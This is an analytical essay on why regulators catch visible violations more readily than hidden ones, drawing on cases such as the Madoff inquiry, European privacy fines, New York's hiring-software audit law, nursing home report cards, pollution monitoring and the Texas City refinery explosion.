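The SEC received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff. *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, published by the SEC's Office of Inspector General in 2009, concluded that these gave the agency "more than ample information" to justify a thorough examination. With proper follow-up, the SEC could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992 onwards. The report found no sign that senior officials had interfered with the staff's work, and attributed the failure to systematic breakdowns in how the SEC conducted examinations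 and investigations.

Madoff claimed to be trading large amounts of shares and options. The SEC could have confirmed or refuted this fairly easily through an independent party, such as the central depository that records who holds American securities. Its staff examined and investigated him several times without completing such a check. One investigation led him to register as an investment adviser, which corrected a visible breach but did not stop the fraud.

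Madoff hid his fraud from his clients, but an agency with the power to demand records could have verified it. The failure supports the claim that serious violations can escape enforcement while minor ones do not, but it gives much less support to the idea that they escape because nobody could have proved them. The Inspector General's findings point to incompetence more than to a shortage of staff time, so the case is also weak evidence that the agency neglected Madoff because it was busy with easier work.

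### European privacy fines

European privacy regulators deal with both kinds of violation. A cookie banner asks a website's visitors to accept files that track them, and anybody can check whether refusing is as easy as accepting. Poor security is far harder to see, because a company can store customers' passwords carelessly for years while its website works normally.

Regulators have punished bad cookie banners. In January 2022 the French regulator CNIL announced fines of €150 million against Google and €60 million against Facebook because their sites let French visitors accept cookies with one click but required several clicks to refuse. In September 2025 it fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million over cookies. On the same day it fined Google €325 million for cookie violations and for placing advertisements among people's emails without their consent.

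Yet some security fines are just as large as the ones for banners, which suggests that visibility does not determine the size of a fine. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach that affected about 29 million accounts worldwide. Three months earlier it had fined Meta €91 million for storing some users' passwords in readable form. Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 after attackers reached the personal data of more than 400,000 customers.

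Visibility seems to matter more for how a case begins and how long it takes. The CNIL checked the Google and Facebook banners online in 2021 and decided both cases by the end of that year. The Irish regulator took about six years to penalise Meta for the 2018 breach. Part of that difference comes from how legal powers are divided. The CNIL can act alone on cookies, but most other major cases against Meta go through Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters, and regulators elsewhere can object to Ireland's draft decision.

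The security failures at British Airways and Facebook came to light after attackers exploited them, and Meta itself told the Irish regulator about the passwords. European law generally requires companies to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning about it, so regulators hear about some hidden failures they would not have known to look for. A company with equally poor security will probably not appear in the record if no attacker has exploited it and the company has not looked for problems itself. Large fines therefore show that regulators take hidden failures seriously once they know about them, but give little indication of how many they miss.

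### Estimating the frauds that nobody caught

These records all omit undetected breaches. If inspectors issue ten times as many citations for falls as for dust, fall breaches could be ten times as common, or the two could be equally common and inspectors ten times as likely to catch the fall breaches.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the share of one kind of hidden violation that is detected. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about one in five large American listed companies. After the accounting scandal at Enron, an Andersen client, broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had reason to look for existing fraud because they did not want to take it on, and journalists and investors hoping to profit from a fall in the share price were looking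 too. Companies with other auditors did not face this extra scrutiny.

The method rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. The other is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both hold, the difference in discovery rates comes entirely from the difference in scrutiny, and

chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

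Dyck and his colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001, too early for the scrutiny to have deterred it, and came to light by the end of 2003. For corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors, their results imply that 51 of the Andersen clients (14.4 percent) were caught, compared with 117 of the others (4.9 percent). Dividing the second percentage by the first gives a detection rate of 34 percent.

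They repeated this for three narrower measures of misconduct and got rates between 29 and 52 percent. Their preferred estimate is 33 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 24 to 45), which pools the corrections with frauds that auditors exposed, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If these were a third of all the large companies committing securities fraud, the full share was about 10 percent.

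These are alleged frauds, because nearly all such lawsuits settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive. The 10 percent figure also depends on applying the pooled detection rate to a wider class of cases. Using the 47 percent detection rate estimated from those cases themselves would lower it to about 7 percent.

The estimate for frauds exposed by auditors rests on only 21 cases, which works out to 7 among Andersen clients and 14 among other companies. If two of the seven had stayed hidden, the estimated detection rate would have been 41 percent instead of 29. When communications and transport companies, which were more common among Andersen's clients, are left out, the estimate rises to 59 percent and is no longer statistically different from full detection. The estimate from corrected accounts barely changes in the same test, so it deserves more trust.

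The assumption that Andersen's clients were typical is hard to check. Before the collapse, they were caught committing fraud about as often as other companies. But if Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients could still have had more undiscovered fraud, and the method would then exaggerate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Dyck and colleagues partly address this concern. Two statistical scores used to detect manipulation in a company's accounts gave no indication that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

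If the new auditors and journalists missed some frauds, the estimate is too low, and more than two-thirds of frauds normally go undetected. The paper therefore presents its estimate as a lower bound. But the estimate could also be too high, because nervous new auditors may have demanded corrections that an ordinary auditor would reasonably have let pass.

### What the counts can settle

Even a rough detection rate lets us compare how often different violations are detected, which the SEC's case counts do not. The agency can detect practically every missing report, while perhaps two in three frauds at large companies never came to light. An enforcer that knows this much more about one kind of violation will pursue it more often unless it deliberately holds back.

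The SEC held back for years. It brought 11 late-filing cases in 2003 and 132 in 2013, although missing reports were just as visible in 2003. Visibility made the later campaign easy, but the SEC still had to decide to run it. Its record is therefore fairly good evidence that visible violations can come to dominate an agency's cases, but weaker evidence that they always will.

Nobody has an equivalent of the Andersen estimate for workplaces or privacy. No new team of inspectors has tested the air in a large share of America's stone workshops, for example. Silica breaches may be rarer than fall breaches, with OSHA catching a similar share of both, or OSHA may be missing nearly all the silica breaches. Another year of citation counts would not help to distinguish these possibilities, but measuring the air at a random sample of sites would.

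## What happens when enforcers wait for complaints?

Complaint counts are about as hard to interpret as citation counts. They rise when there are more breaches, but also when more people notice the breaches or find it easier to report them. Roughly,

complaints = breaches × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports

Under complaint-driven enforcement, agencies act mainly on reports from the public, so officials go where complaints are most frequent. Those places may have the most breaches, or just the most people who report them.

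### Homelessness calls in San Francisco

San Francisco has 24 ordinances against things homeless people do in public, such as camping, sitting on the pavement and begging. Anyone walking past can see a breach. To study how police enforced these rules for *Complaint-Oriented Policing*, Herring (2019) went on 23 ride-alongs with the police unit that handled homelessness. He spent nine months living alongside homeless people on the streets, in shelters and in cheap hotels, and analysed 3.9 million records of calls to 911 (emergencies) and 311 (city services).

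Dispatchers sent officers to 57,374 homelessness complaints in 2012 and 98,793 in 2017, an increase of 72 percent. Reports to 311 rose almost ninefold over the same years, from 9,590 to 84,486. But the number of people living without shelter grew by less than 1 percent between 2013 and 2017. That figure comes from single-night counts, which always miss some people, but they would have had to miss a much larger share in 2017 than in 2013 for the true increase to be 72 percent.

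The city had more potential callers, and calling had become easier. In about a decade it gained more than 100,000 residents and 180,000 jobs, and developers built flats and offices on old industrial land where people had camped out of sight. In 2015 the city's 311 app, which already took reports of potholes and graffiti, added a "homeless concerns" category, so residents could send in a photograph of a tent. Herring doesn't estimate how much each change contributed.

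The calls largely determined where officers went. The lieutenant in charge of the homelessness unit told Herring that over 90 percent of police encounters with homeless people began with a complaint. On one morning shift, two officers drove past eleven tents to reach one that someone had complained about, although all twelve broke the same ban on "illegal lodging".

In 89 percent of these dispatches, officers told the person to move along without arresting or citing them. Herring and two colleagues asked 351 homeless people where they had gone after their most recent order to move. Ninety-one percent had stayed outdoors, and 64 percent had moved only a few blocks. The next caller was often nearby, and 80 addresses averaged a call a week over eight years. In the month after police cleared the largest camp, complaints across the city rose by about 30 percent.

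The police closed thousands of complaints a month, but about as many people broke the ordinances as before. One officer called the work "a big game of whack-a-mole". The officers also suspected that answering calls faster encouraged people to make more of them. If they were right, the number of complaints depends partly on how well an agency responds to them.

Some callers had more influence than others. Business improvement districts, where firms pay an extra tax for cleaning and security, covered 5 percent of the city's land but accounted for 28 to 32 percent of the dispatches. These are busy commercial areas, so they may have had more homeless people. An incident during a patrol ride is better evidence of unequal influence. An officer working through his queue took a call from his lieutenant, then told Herring they had to clear a plaza near a local politician's home.

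Herring has some evidence that the calls held up other work. One evening, while six officers were offering homeless people bus tickets out of town, one of them pointed to a domestic abuse call that had gone unanswered for over an hour. This single example suggests that many minor complaints can delay the response to a serious one. Because the abuse call was itself a complaint, the example isn't evidence about violations that no one reports.

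### Who reports, and who stays silent

If few reports come from a neighbourhood, it may have few problems, or its residents may not report the ones they have. Researchers can sometimes check the reports against an independent measure. One group compared 311 complaints about New York apartment buildings with their condition and found that many social and economic factors affected who complained.

*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a method that uses repeat reports instead of the independent measure. After one person reports a fallen tree, others may report the same tree until the city removes it. If residents report at a steady rate, the average time between the first and second reports equals the average time between the tree's fall and the first report, which nobody can observe. If second reports take 4 days in one neighbourhood and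 12 days in another, fallen trees in the second neighbourhood also go unreported for about three times as long.

The researchers applied this method to more than 100,000 reports made to New York's parks department, correcting for trees that the city removes before anyone reports them again. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others, and richer and better-educated neighbourhoods tended to report faster. The method assumes that one resident's report doesn't make another resident less likely to report the same problem. If people in close-knit neighbourhoods tell each other that they have already called, those neighbourhoods will look slower to report than they are.

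A city that knows about such gaps can correct for them, for example by sending inspectors to the neighbourhoods that report slowly. But the method needs at least one report of each problem, so it cannot estimate how many problems go unreported when nobody can see them.

Complaints prompted more than a fifth of OSHA's inspections in fiscal 2025. An agency can rely on complaints to find the most dangerous workplaces only if workers complain most where conditions are worst. In *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers American wage and workplace safety law, Weil and Pyles found that complaint rates varied widely between industries and that differences in compliance explained relatively little of the variation. Complaints could still match conditions more closely within an industry. A worker in a dangerous warehouse may well be more likely to complain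 than one in a safe warehouse, even if warehouse workers as a group complain less than hospital workers.

In a more recent survey, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) asked retail and food service workers about violations of labour standards, such as the minimum wage and overtime pay, and what they did in response. Thirty-eight percent had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5 percent complained, mostly to their managers, and 1.4 percent reported it to a state or federal agency. This means that about 5 of every 1,000 workers surveyed had reported a violation to the government.

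Weil and colleagues attribute the low rate of reporting to fear of retaliation. Hidden evidence explains little of it, since underpaid workers can often see the breach on their own payslips. They also found that union members were about eight times as likely as non-members to complain to the government. The survey covers only two industries and mostly concerns pay, but fear of losing a job presumably also applies to a warehouse worker who wants to report a blocked exit.

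### What complaints are good for

An agency could not just stop taking complaints from the public. According to the argument for fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, complaints save the agency long hours of searching at random for each blocked exit.

People on site also know things an inspector would miss. A night-shift worker may know that the supervisor locks the fire door at ten every evening to prevent theft, while an inspector who comes at noon will find it open.

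Complaints also let the people who suffer from a violation decide what deserves attention. Without complaints, officials set the priorities themselves and may prefer cases that win headlines or are easy to count. A targeting formula can be biased too, because one trained on past citations will send inspectors back to the places they have always gone.

This last argument holds only to the extent that the people who complain are the people who get hurt. In San Francisco, most callers were reporting a nuisance, and the police disrupted the lives of the people being reported. Among the retail and food workers, most victims did not complain. The argument fails altogether when victims don't know that anything has happened to them, as was the case under a New York law on hiring software.

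### What a job applicant can see

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses.

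The bias test compares the rates at which the software selects people from different groups. Suppose it sends 100 of 500 men and 60 of 400 women on to an interview, for selection rates of 20 percent and 15 percent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one, so the "impact ratio" for women is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and still comply with it, though the same ratio might cause trouble under discrimination law.

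An applicant can check whether an employer has posted a summary or sent her a notice, but she cannot see whether software ranked her or how she would have fared without it. If an employer uses a tool without disclosing it, the evidence of the breach is the missing summary and notice, which would also be missing if the employer read every application by hand.

Even an employer that uses hiring software may not need an audit. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement. A company that interviews only the 50 applicants with the highest scores clearly has to comply, but one whose recruiters also consider the CV, the cover letter and a writing test can decide that the score never gets the most weight. Each employer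 makes this judgement for itself and doesn't have to publish it. A recruiter may not know exactly how much weight she gave the score, and an outsider has no way to find out.

Wright and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Null Compliance*, when 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Wright and colleagues did not treat these low counts as evidence of low compliance. Among employers with a duty to post an audit, the share that had done so could be anywhere from fewer than one in twenty to all of them, depending on how many of the other 373 used a tool that met the definition. Public evidence cannot narrow that range, so a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. The paper's term for this situation is "null compliance".

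Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be fairly even-handed by this measure. But an employer with a ratio of 0.5 has an obvious reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so employers with high ratios may be overrepresented in the published results.

A posted audit also leaves out a lot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The audit can also exclude some past data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the choice. If a tool's ratio for women was 0.6 from January to June and 0.9 from July to December, an audit of only the second half would report 0.9. Readers would learn that the first six months were excluded, but not that the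 ratio was 0.6 during that time.

### Two complaints in two years

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and chose to rely mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published an assessment of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

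The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The sample was only 12 calls, three of which were routed correctly, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

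Bad routing, however, explains few of the missing complaints. If three calls in four were misrouted and every complaint came by phone, two recorded complaints would mean about eight attempts. Even if only one call in twenty got through, there would have been about 40 attempts in two years, in a city with more than four million workers. Most of the missing complaints must never have been attempted, because applicants did not know about the tool or the law, or saw no point in complaining.

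The department did look for violations itself once, reviewing 32 companies and finding one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Nobody has ruled on these 17, and some may turn out to be harmless. But if even half were real, the department missed most of the violations in documents it had chosen to review.

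The review's sample excluded employers that had posted no audits. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified employers with posted audits. The review therefore examined employers that had at least tried to comply, and gave the others another reason not to post.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had hardly any way to find such evidence, since a lack of complaints doesn't show compliance here any more than it did with the stuck valves. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of posted audits. It declined to research why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without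 relying on complaints, citing limited resources. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

### Why the posted audits escaped scrutiny

Visibility alone does not seem to bring enforcement, even for the public part of the law. Anyone could read the 32 companies' audits online, but the department found only one problem in them and brought few enforcement actions of any kind.

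In its late-filing cases, the SEC has a list of every company that must file a report, so it can see at once which reports are missing. New York has no list of employers that use hiring software in a way that triggers the law, and employers decide for themselves whether they must publish an audit. This makes the duty much harder to enforce, because before the department can treat a missing audit as a violation, it has to find out what software the employer uses and how much its recruiters rely on it.

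It takes a minute to see that an employer has posted an audit, but judging whether the auditor used suitable data requires some knowledge of statistics. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner at the time, warned the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that her agency had no special expertise in AI or discrimination and that the administration that enacted the law had provided no new resources to fill the gap. She described an "education-first approach" and noted that few complaints had come in.

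Lack of expertise is only part of the explanation, because help was available. The department had a formal enforcement workbook but did not use it, and according to DLA Piper, it failed to consult the city's technology office about possible violations.

The department was active overall. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in March that the department had carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year. It had also won $38.9 million from Starbucks over workers' schedules, the largest worker protection settlement in the city's history. Employees know when their shifts change, so they could complain about this violation, and the department could win them money.

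That may be another reason the hiring law came last. Levine said the department prioritises monetary relief for workers, and he reported $47.5 million of it for the year. A case over a missing bias audit could bring the city a penalty, but it would be hard to say which applicants had lost money or how much. An agency that judges itself by the money it returns to people has little reason to take such a case. This is an inference from how the department reports its results, and nobody there has given it as a reason.

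New York's fines were probably large enough to make a bias audit worthwhile, but an employer had little reason to expect to be fined. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 (an invented figure). An employer facing that maximum fine should pay for the audit even if it sees only a 4 percent chance of being fined.

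In enforcing Local Law 144, the department neglected most of the visible evidence, as well as the hidden question of whether employers were using biased software. This record fits poorly with the idea that regulators pursue whatever is easy to see. It better fits a weaker claim, that visible violations take less work to pursue once enforcers decide to pursue them. It also suggests that lawmakers can make a visible duty hard to observe by letting the regulated company decide whether the duty applies.

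### What the city changed in 2026

Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and put Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of the department. Its budget grew, but hiring lagged. In March the department had 484 authorized positions and 425 employees. By May, Levine reported, it had 561 authorized positions, its most ever, but only 409 employees.

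In both months Levine gave the council long lists of cases and settlements involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and others, but none concerned Local Law 144. He had been in office for less than six months, and complex cases take longer than that, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence about his priorities.

The city showed signs of more interest in AI later in the year. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported on the city council's first citywide AI hearing, in October, and on a strategy Levine had outlined the week before, which emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client alert from the law firm, describes a new Research and Analytics Division at the department whose areas of scrutiny include algorithmic decision-making. The firm advised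 companies to take an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Law firms have an interest in making enforcement sound imminent, but the new division could supply some of the technical skill that Mayuga said her agency lacked.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A council bill introduced in May would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal. According to Hoodline, the office would also do public outreach and could recommend enforcement actions to other agencies.

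A portal would stop complaints from going to the wrong agency, but it would not help a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her last. To learn how many employers break the law, the department could ask a random sample of them which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give the results. It turned down similar advice in 2025.

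## Does enforcing the visible rule weaken attention to the hidden one?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection won $38.9 million from Starbucks over short-notice shift changes while doing little to enforce the law on hiring software. The Starbucks case may have drawn attention away from the hiring law, but the department might have neglected that law anyway. Telling which happened requires some idea of what the department would have done without the Starbucks case.

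### Two comparisons

Within an agency, enforcing the visible rule may take inspectors' time away from the hidden one. Suppose a workplace regulator opens an online complaint form in half of its offices, chosen at random. Every office used to carry out ten refinery inspections a year. A year later, the offices with the form carry out seven and the others nine. The offices without the form lost one inspection for some other reason, perhaps a hiring freeze, so the form explains only two of the three lost in the offices that have it. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison.

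Enforcing a visible rule could change how a firm's safety staff divide their effort. To test this, researchers need to compare firms that face new pressure over visible matters with firms that do not, and measure hidden safety in both groups. Hidden safety is hard to measure, because a failure that researchers could easily measure would hardly be hidden. Most researchers instead measure something that is only harder to see than what the government enforces or publishes.

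### Report cards for nursing homes

In April 2002 the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states. The scores included the share of residents who were confined to bed or needed help with daily activities, but left out much of what government inspectors check on their yearly visits, which cover about 190 items. Homes in other states did not join until November, so they could serve as a comparison group for seven months.

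Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that they had cut staff or other resources for care, which suggests that they had shifted effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu's companion paper on the same programme, indicates the size of the shift. It covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002. The programme lowered the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems by about one percentage point, against an average of 4.6 percent. The share confined to bed also fell, but the other three published measures Lu tested barely moved. The programme also added about 1.2 citations per inspection.

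The extra citations were mainly in two areas that the published scores did not cover, residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Citations for unpublished aspects of care hardly changed. Lu suggests that some of those tasks overlap with the published ones. For example, a nurse who gets a resident out of bed more often may also notice a sore sooner. Nonprofit homes shifted their effort about as much as for-profit ones, so profit-seeking alone does not explain the shift.

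This is the best statistical evidence for crowding out inside organisations, because it has a comparison group and measures both kinds of quality. Citations in the pilot states and elsewhere also followed parallel trends until the programme began. But the unpublished items were not really hidden, because inspectors still checked them and a determined family could look up the results. Homes might neglect things even more when nobody checks them, or those things might already have been in such poor shape that they could hardly get worse.

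Citation counts also depend on how strict the inspectors are. If inspectors in the pilot states had become stricter, citations would have risen without any change in the homes, although citations for care should then have risen too. The companion paper covers only the first six months of the programme. Other researchers used the same staggered start with data from 1999 to 2005 and found that the programme was generally unrelated to the quality of the homes.

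Lu also warns against assuming that residents were worse off overall. If the published measures mattered most to residents' health, shifting effort to those measures could have been a good use of limited staff. Whether crowding out does harm depends on how much each kind of work helps residents, which citation counts don't measure.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

American counties must keep the fine particles in their air below federal limits or face costly restrictions on local industry. In the early 1990s, a monitoring site cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure only once every six days. It publishes the dates before the year begins.

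Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 sites that measured particle pollution one day in six. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6 percent higher on the unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit.

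Some local governments seem to have contributed. Many issue public warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10 percent more likely to issue one on a day when the monitors were running.

Polluters do not seem to have been shifting emissions from monitored days to unmonitored ones, which would be crowding out. Zou could test this because 490 of the monitoring sites closed during the period. After a site closed, pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have been running and hardly changed on the others. If polluters had been shifting emissions, those other days should have become cleaner.

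Monitoring had therefore reduced pollution on one day in six and left the other five days roughly unchanged. A regulator who trusted the readings would have thought the air was cleaner than it was, but people nearby still breathed slightly less pollution than they would have without the monitor. The study is good evidence that polluters neglect what nobody measures, but it also suggests that measuring one day did not make the others worse.

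More frequent checks seem to reduce the gaming. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Local officials may also have some control over whether a monitor runs. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

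### Injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level transmitter, sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody had repaired them.

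Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told a visiting BP executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever". That rate mostly reflects common accidents to individual workers, such as slips and falls. It is a poor guide to process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and energy inside the equipment. But the board found that BP relied only on personal injury measures in its incentive programmes and plant goals.

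Process safety at Texas City was getting worse in the same period. In March 2004 a pipe ruptured and started a fire that caused $30 million in damage. In September hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally. By the end of the year, staff had completed only 33 percent of the corrective actions from investigations of process safety incidents.

The safety board also urged BP to commission an outside review, known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of the company's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created "a false sense of confidence". It also found that head office had overloaded refinery staff with well-meant initiatives, which may have undermined process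 safety.

Overload weakens attention to the hidden rule because enforcing the visible one takes up time. False confidence weakens it without using anyone's time. A manager who believes that a low injury rate proves the plant is safe will leave the valves untested even with technicians to spare. The multitask model from economics doesn't account for this danger, because the manager in it knows what each task achieves. Hiring more staff would relieve the overload but wouldn't correct the mistaken belief.

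BP's response to its own auditors is the strongest sign that attention to visible safety displaced attention to hidden hazards. In March 2004, the auditors reported that business units across the company tolerated breaches of basic safety rules, managed safety poorly, lacked competent safety leadership and monitored too little. The executive in charge of refining responded mainly by pushing for compliance with the company's "Golden Rules", which dealt mostly with personal hazards such as working at heights and entering confined spaces. Managers at the Texas City refinery added punishments for workers who broke safety rules, but the refinery still had no plan to reverse the decline in process safety.

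But BP was also cutting costs. In 1999 it told its refineries to reduce fixed costs by 25 percent, and Texas City came close to that target. The refinery's capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45 percent in one year. These cuts might have left the refinery with the same faulty equipment even if BP had never tracked injuries.

The Baker Panel could not determine whether BP's emphasis on personal safety weakened its attention to less visible hazards. Its charter excluded investigating the causes of the accident, and it did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money from safety projects. It also had no comparison group, because BP emphasized personal safety throughout the company. Texas City shows that a firm's visible safety can improve while its hidden safety decays, but not that the improvement causes the decay.

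### Enforcement that spreads

Three other studies found that enforcement improved more than its immediate target. California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. David Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

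If both figures are right, the average cost per injury fell by about 19 percent, because total costs fell by a larger percentage than the number of injuries. Firms' efforts to prevent cuts and bruises therefore probably did not lead to more broken backs.

An enforcement action can also affect firms that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases naming employers that broke safety and health rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000, and the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications. An employer fined $41,000 probably resembles one fined $39,000 in most respects except the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other workplaces.

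Johnson found that those workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. If he is right, the effect may be weaker for hazards that workers don't know about.

The effects of fines on polluters can spread in the same way. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, tracked suspended solids and organic matter that uses up oxygen in rivers in the wastewater of 251 American paper mills over 14 years. State regulators issued only 39 relevant fines in that time, averaging about $32,700. In the year after a fine, other mills in the same state cut their discharges of organic matter by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent.

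The typical mill was already well within the law, discharging on average less than 40 percent of the organic matter and about 30 percent of the solids it was allowed. Mills still had a reason to cut further, because discharges vary with the weather and the state of the microbes that treat the water, so a mill with a low average can exceed its limit in some months. A fine against another mill in the state makes exceeding the limit look more expensive.

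These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that visible enforcement generally makes firms less safe, but none of the three studies measured a hidden hazard. The mills reported both pollutants every month, and the other two studies counted injuries, the same measure that misled BP. By that measure, the Texas City refinery would have looked like a success in July 2004. Injury counts also miss diseases that develop slowly, such as silicosis.

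The inspections and press releases also covered more than visible rules. A California inspector could look at a machine's wiring as well as the exits, and a $40,000 fine might be for either. The studies show that general safety enforcement works, but this does not establish that enforcing the exit rule makes anyone test the valves.

### When visible and hidden safety go together

A shared physical process is the most reliable link between the two. Paper mills treat their wastewater with microbes, which removes organic matter and solids together. Shimshack and Ward found that after a fine, mills at greater risk of breaking the limit on organic matter made larger cuts in both, so solids fell at least partly as a side effect. In the nursing homes, under a single programme, unpublished care held steady where it overlapped with published care, but quality of life, which competed for the same nurses,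 got worse.

Before writing a rule, a regulator can check whether complying with it would also expose hidden failures. For example, enforcing a rule that relief valves carry a tag will probably uncover some stuck valves if a technician has to open the valve to fit the tag, but it won't if she can print the tag at her desk.

How well a firm can predict what the inspector will check also matters. The nursing homes knew which measures the government would publish, and the counties knew which days the monitors would run, so both could concentrate on those. A firm that expects an inspector to arrive at random and check anything has more reason to keep the whole workplace safe. This could explain why the California inspections reduced injuries so broadly, though the study did not test it. The effect of an inspection may also be brief. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025) found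 that nursing homes responded strongly to a central inspection in several important areas, but that nearly all of the responses stopped as soon as it ended.

New visible duties are most likely to displace hidden safety work in firms that are already short of money or staff. A firm that can hire more people may not have to choose between the two, but one that is cutting its budget by a quarter has to drop something, and its managers will be tempted to drop work whose absence nobody will notice this year.

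Good management is a different kind of shared cause. A well-run plant tends to have both clear exits and working valves, so the two often go together across firms. But enforcing one won't necessarily improve the other, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Plant | Exits clear, before | Valves tested, before | Exits clear, after a crackdown on exits | Valves tested, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
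| Well run | 95% | 90% | 99% | 85% |
| Badly run | 70% | 50% | 90% | 40% |

Both plants test fewer valves after the crackdown, but the one with clearer exits still tests far more than the other. Blocked exits can therefore help an inspector decide which plant to visit first, even though citing them doesn't get valves tested. The nursing-home inspections fit this pattern. The homes made a special effort while inspectors were there, so their ratings probably overstated the usual quality of care, but the ratings still predicted which homes were better.

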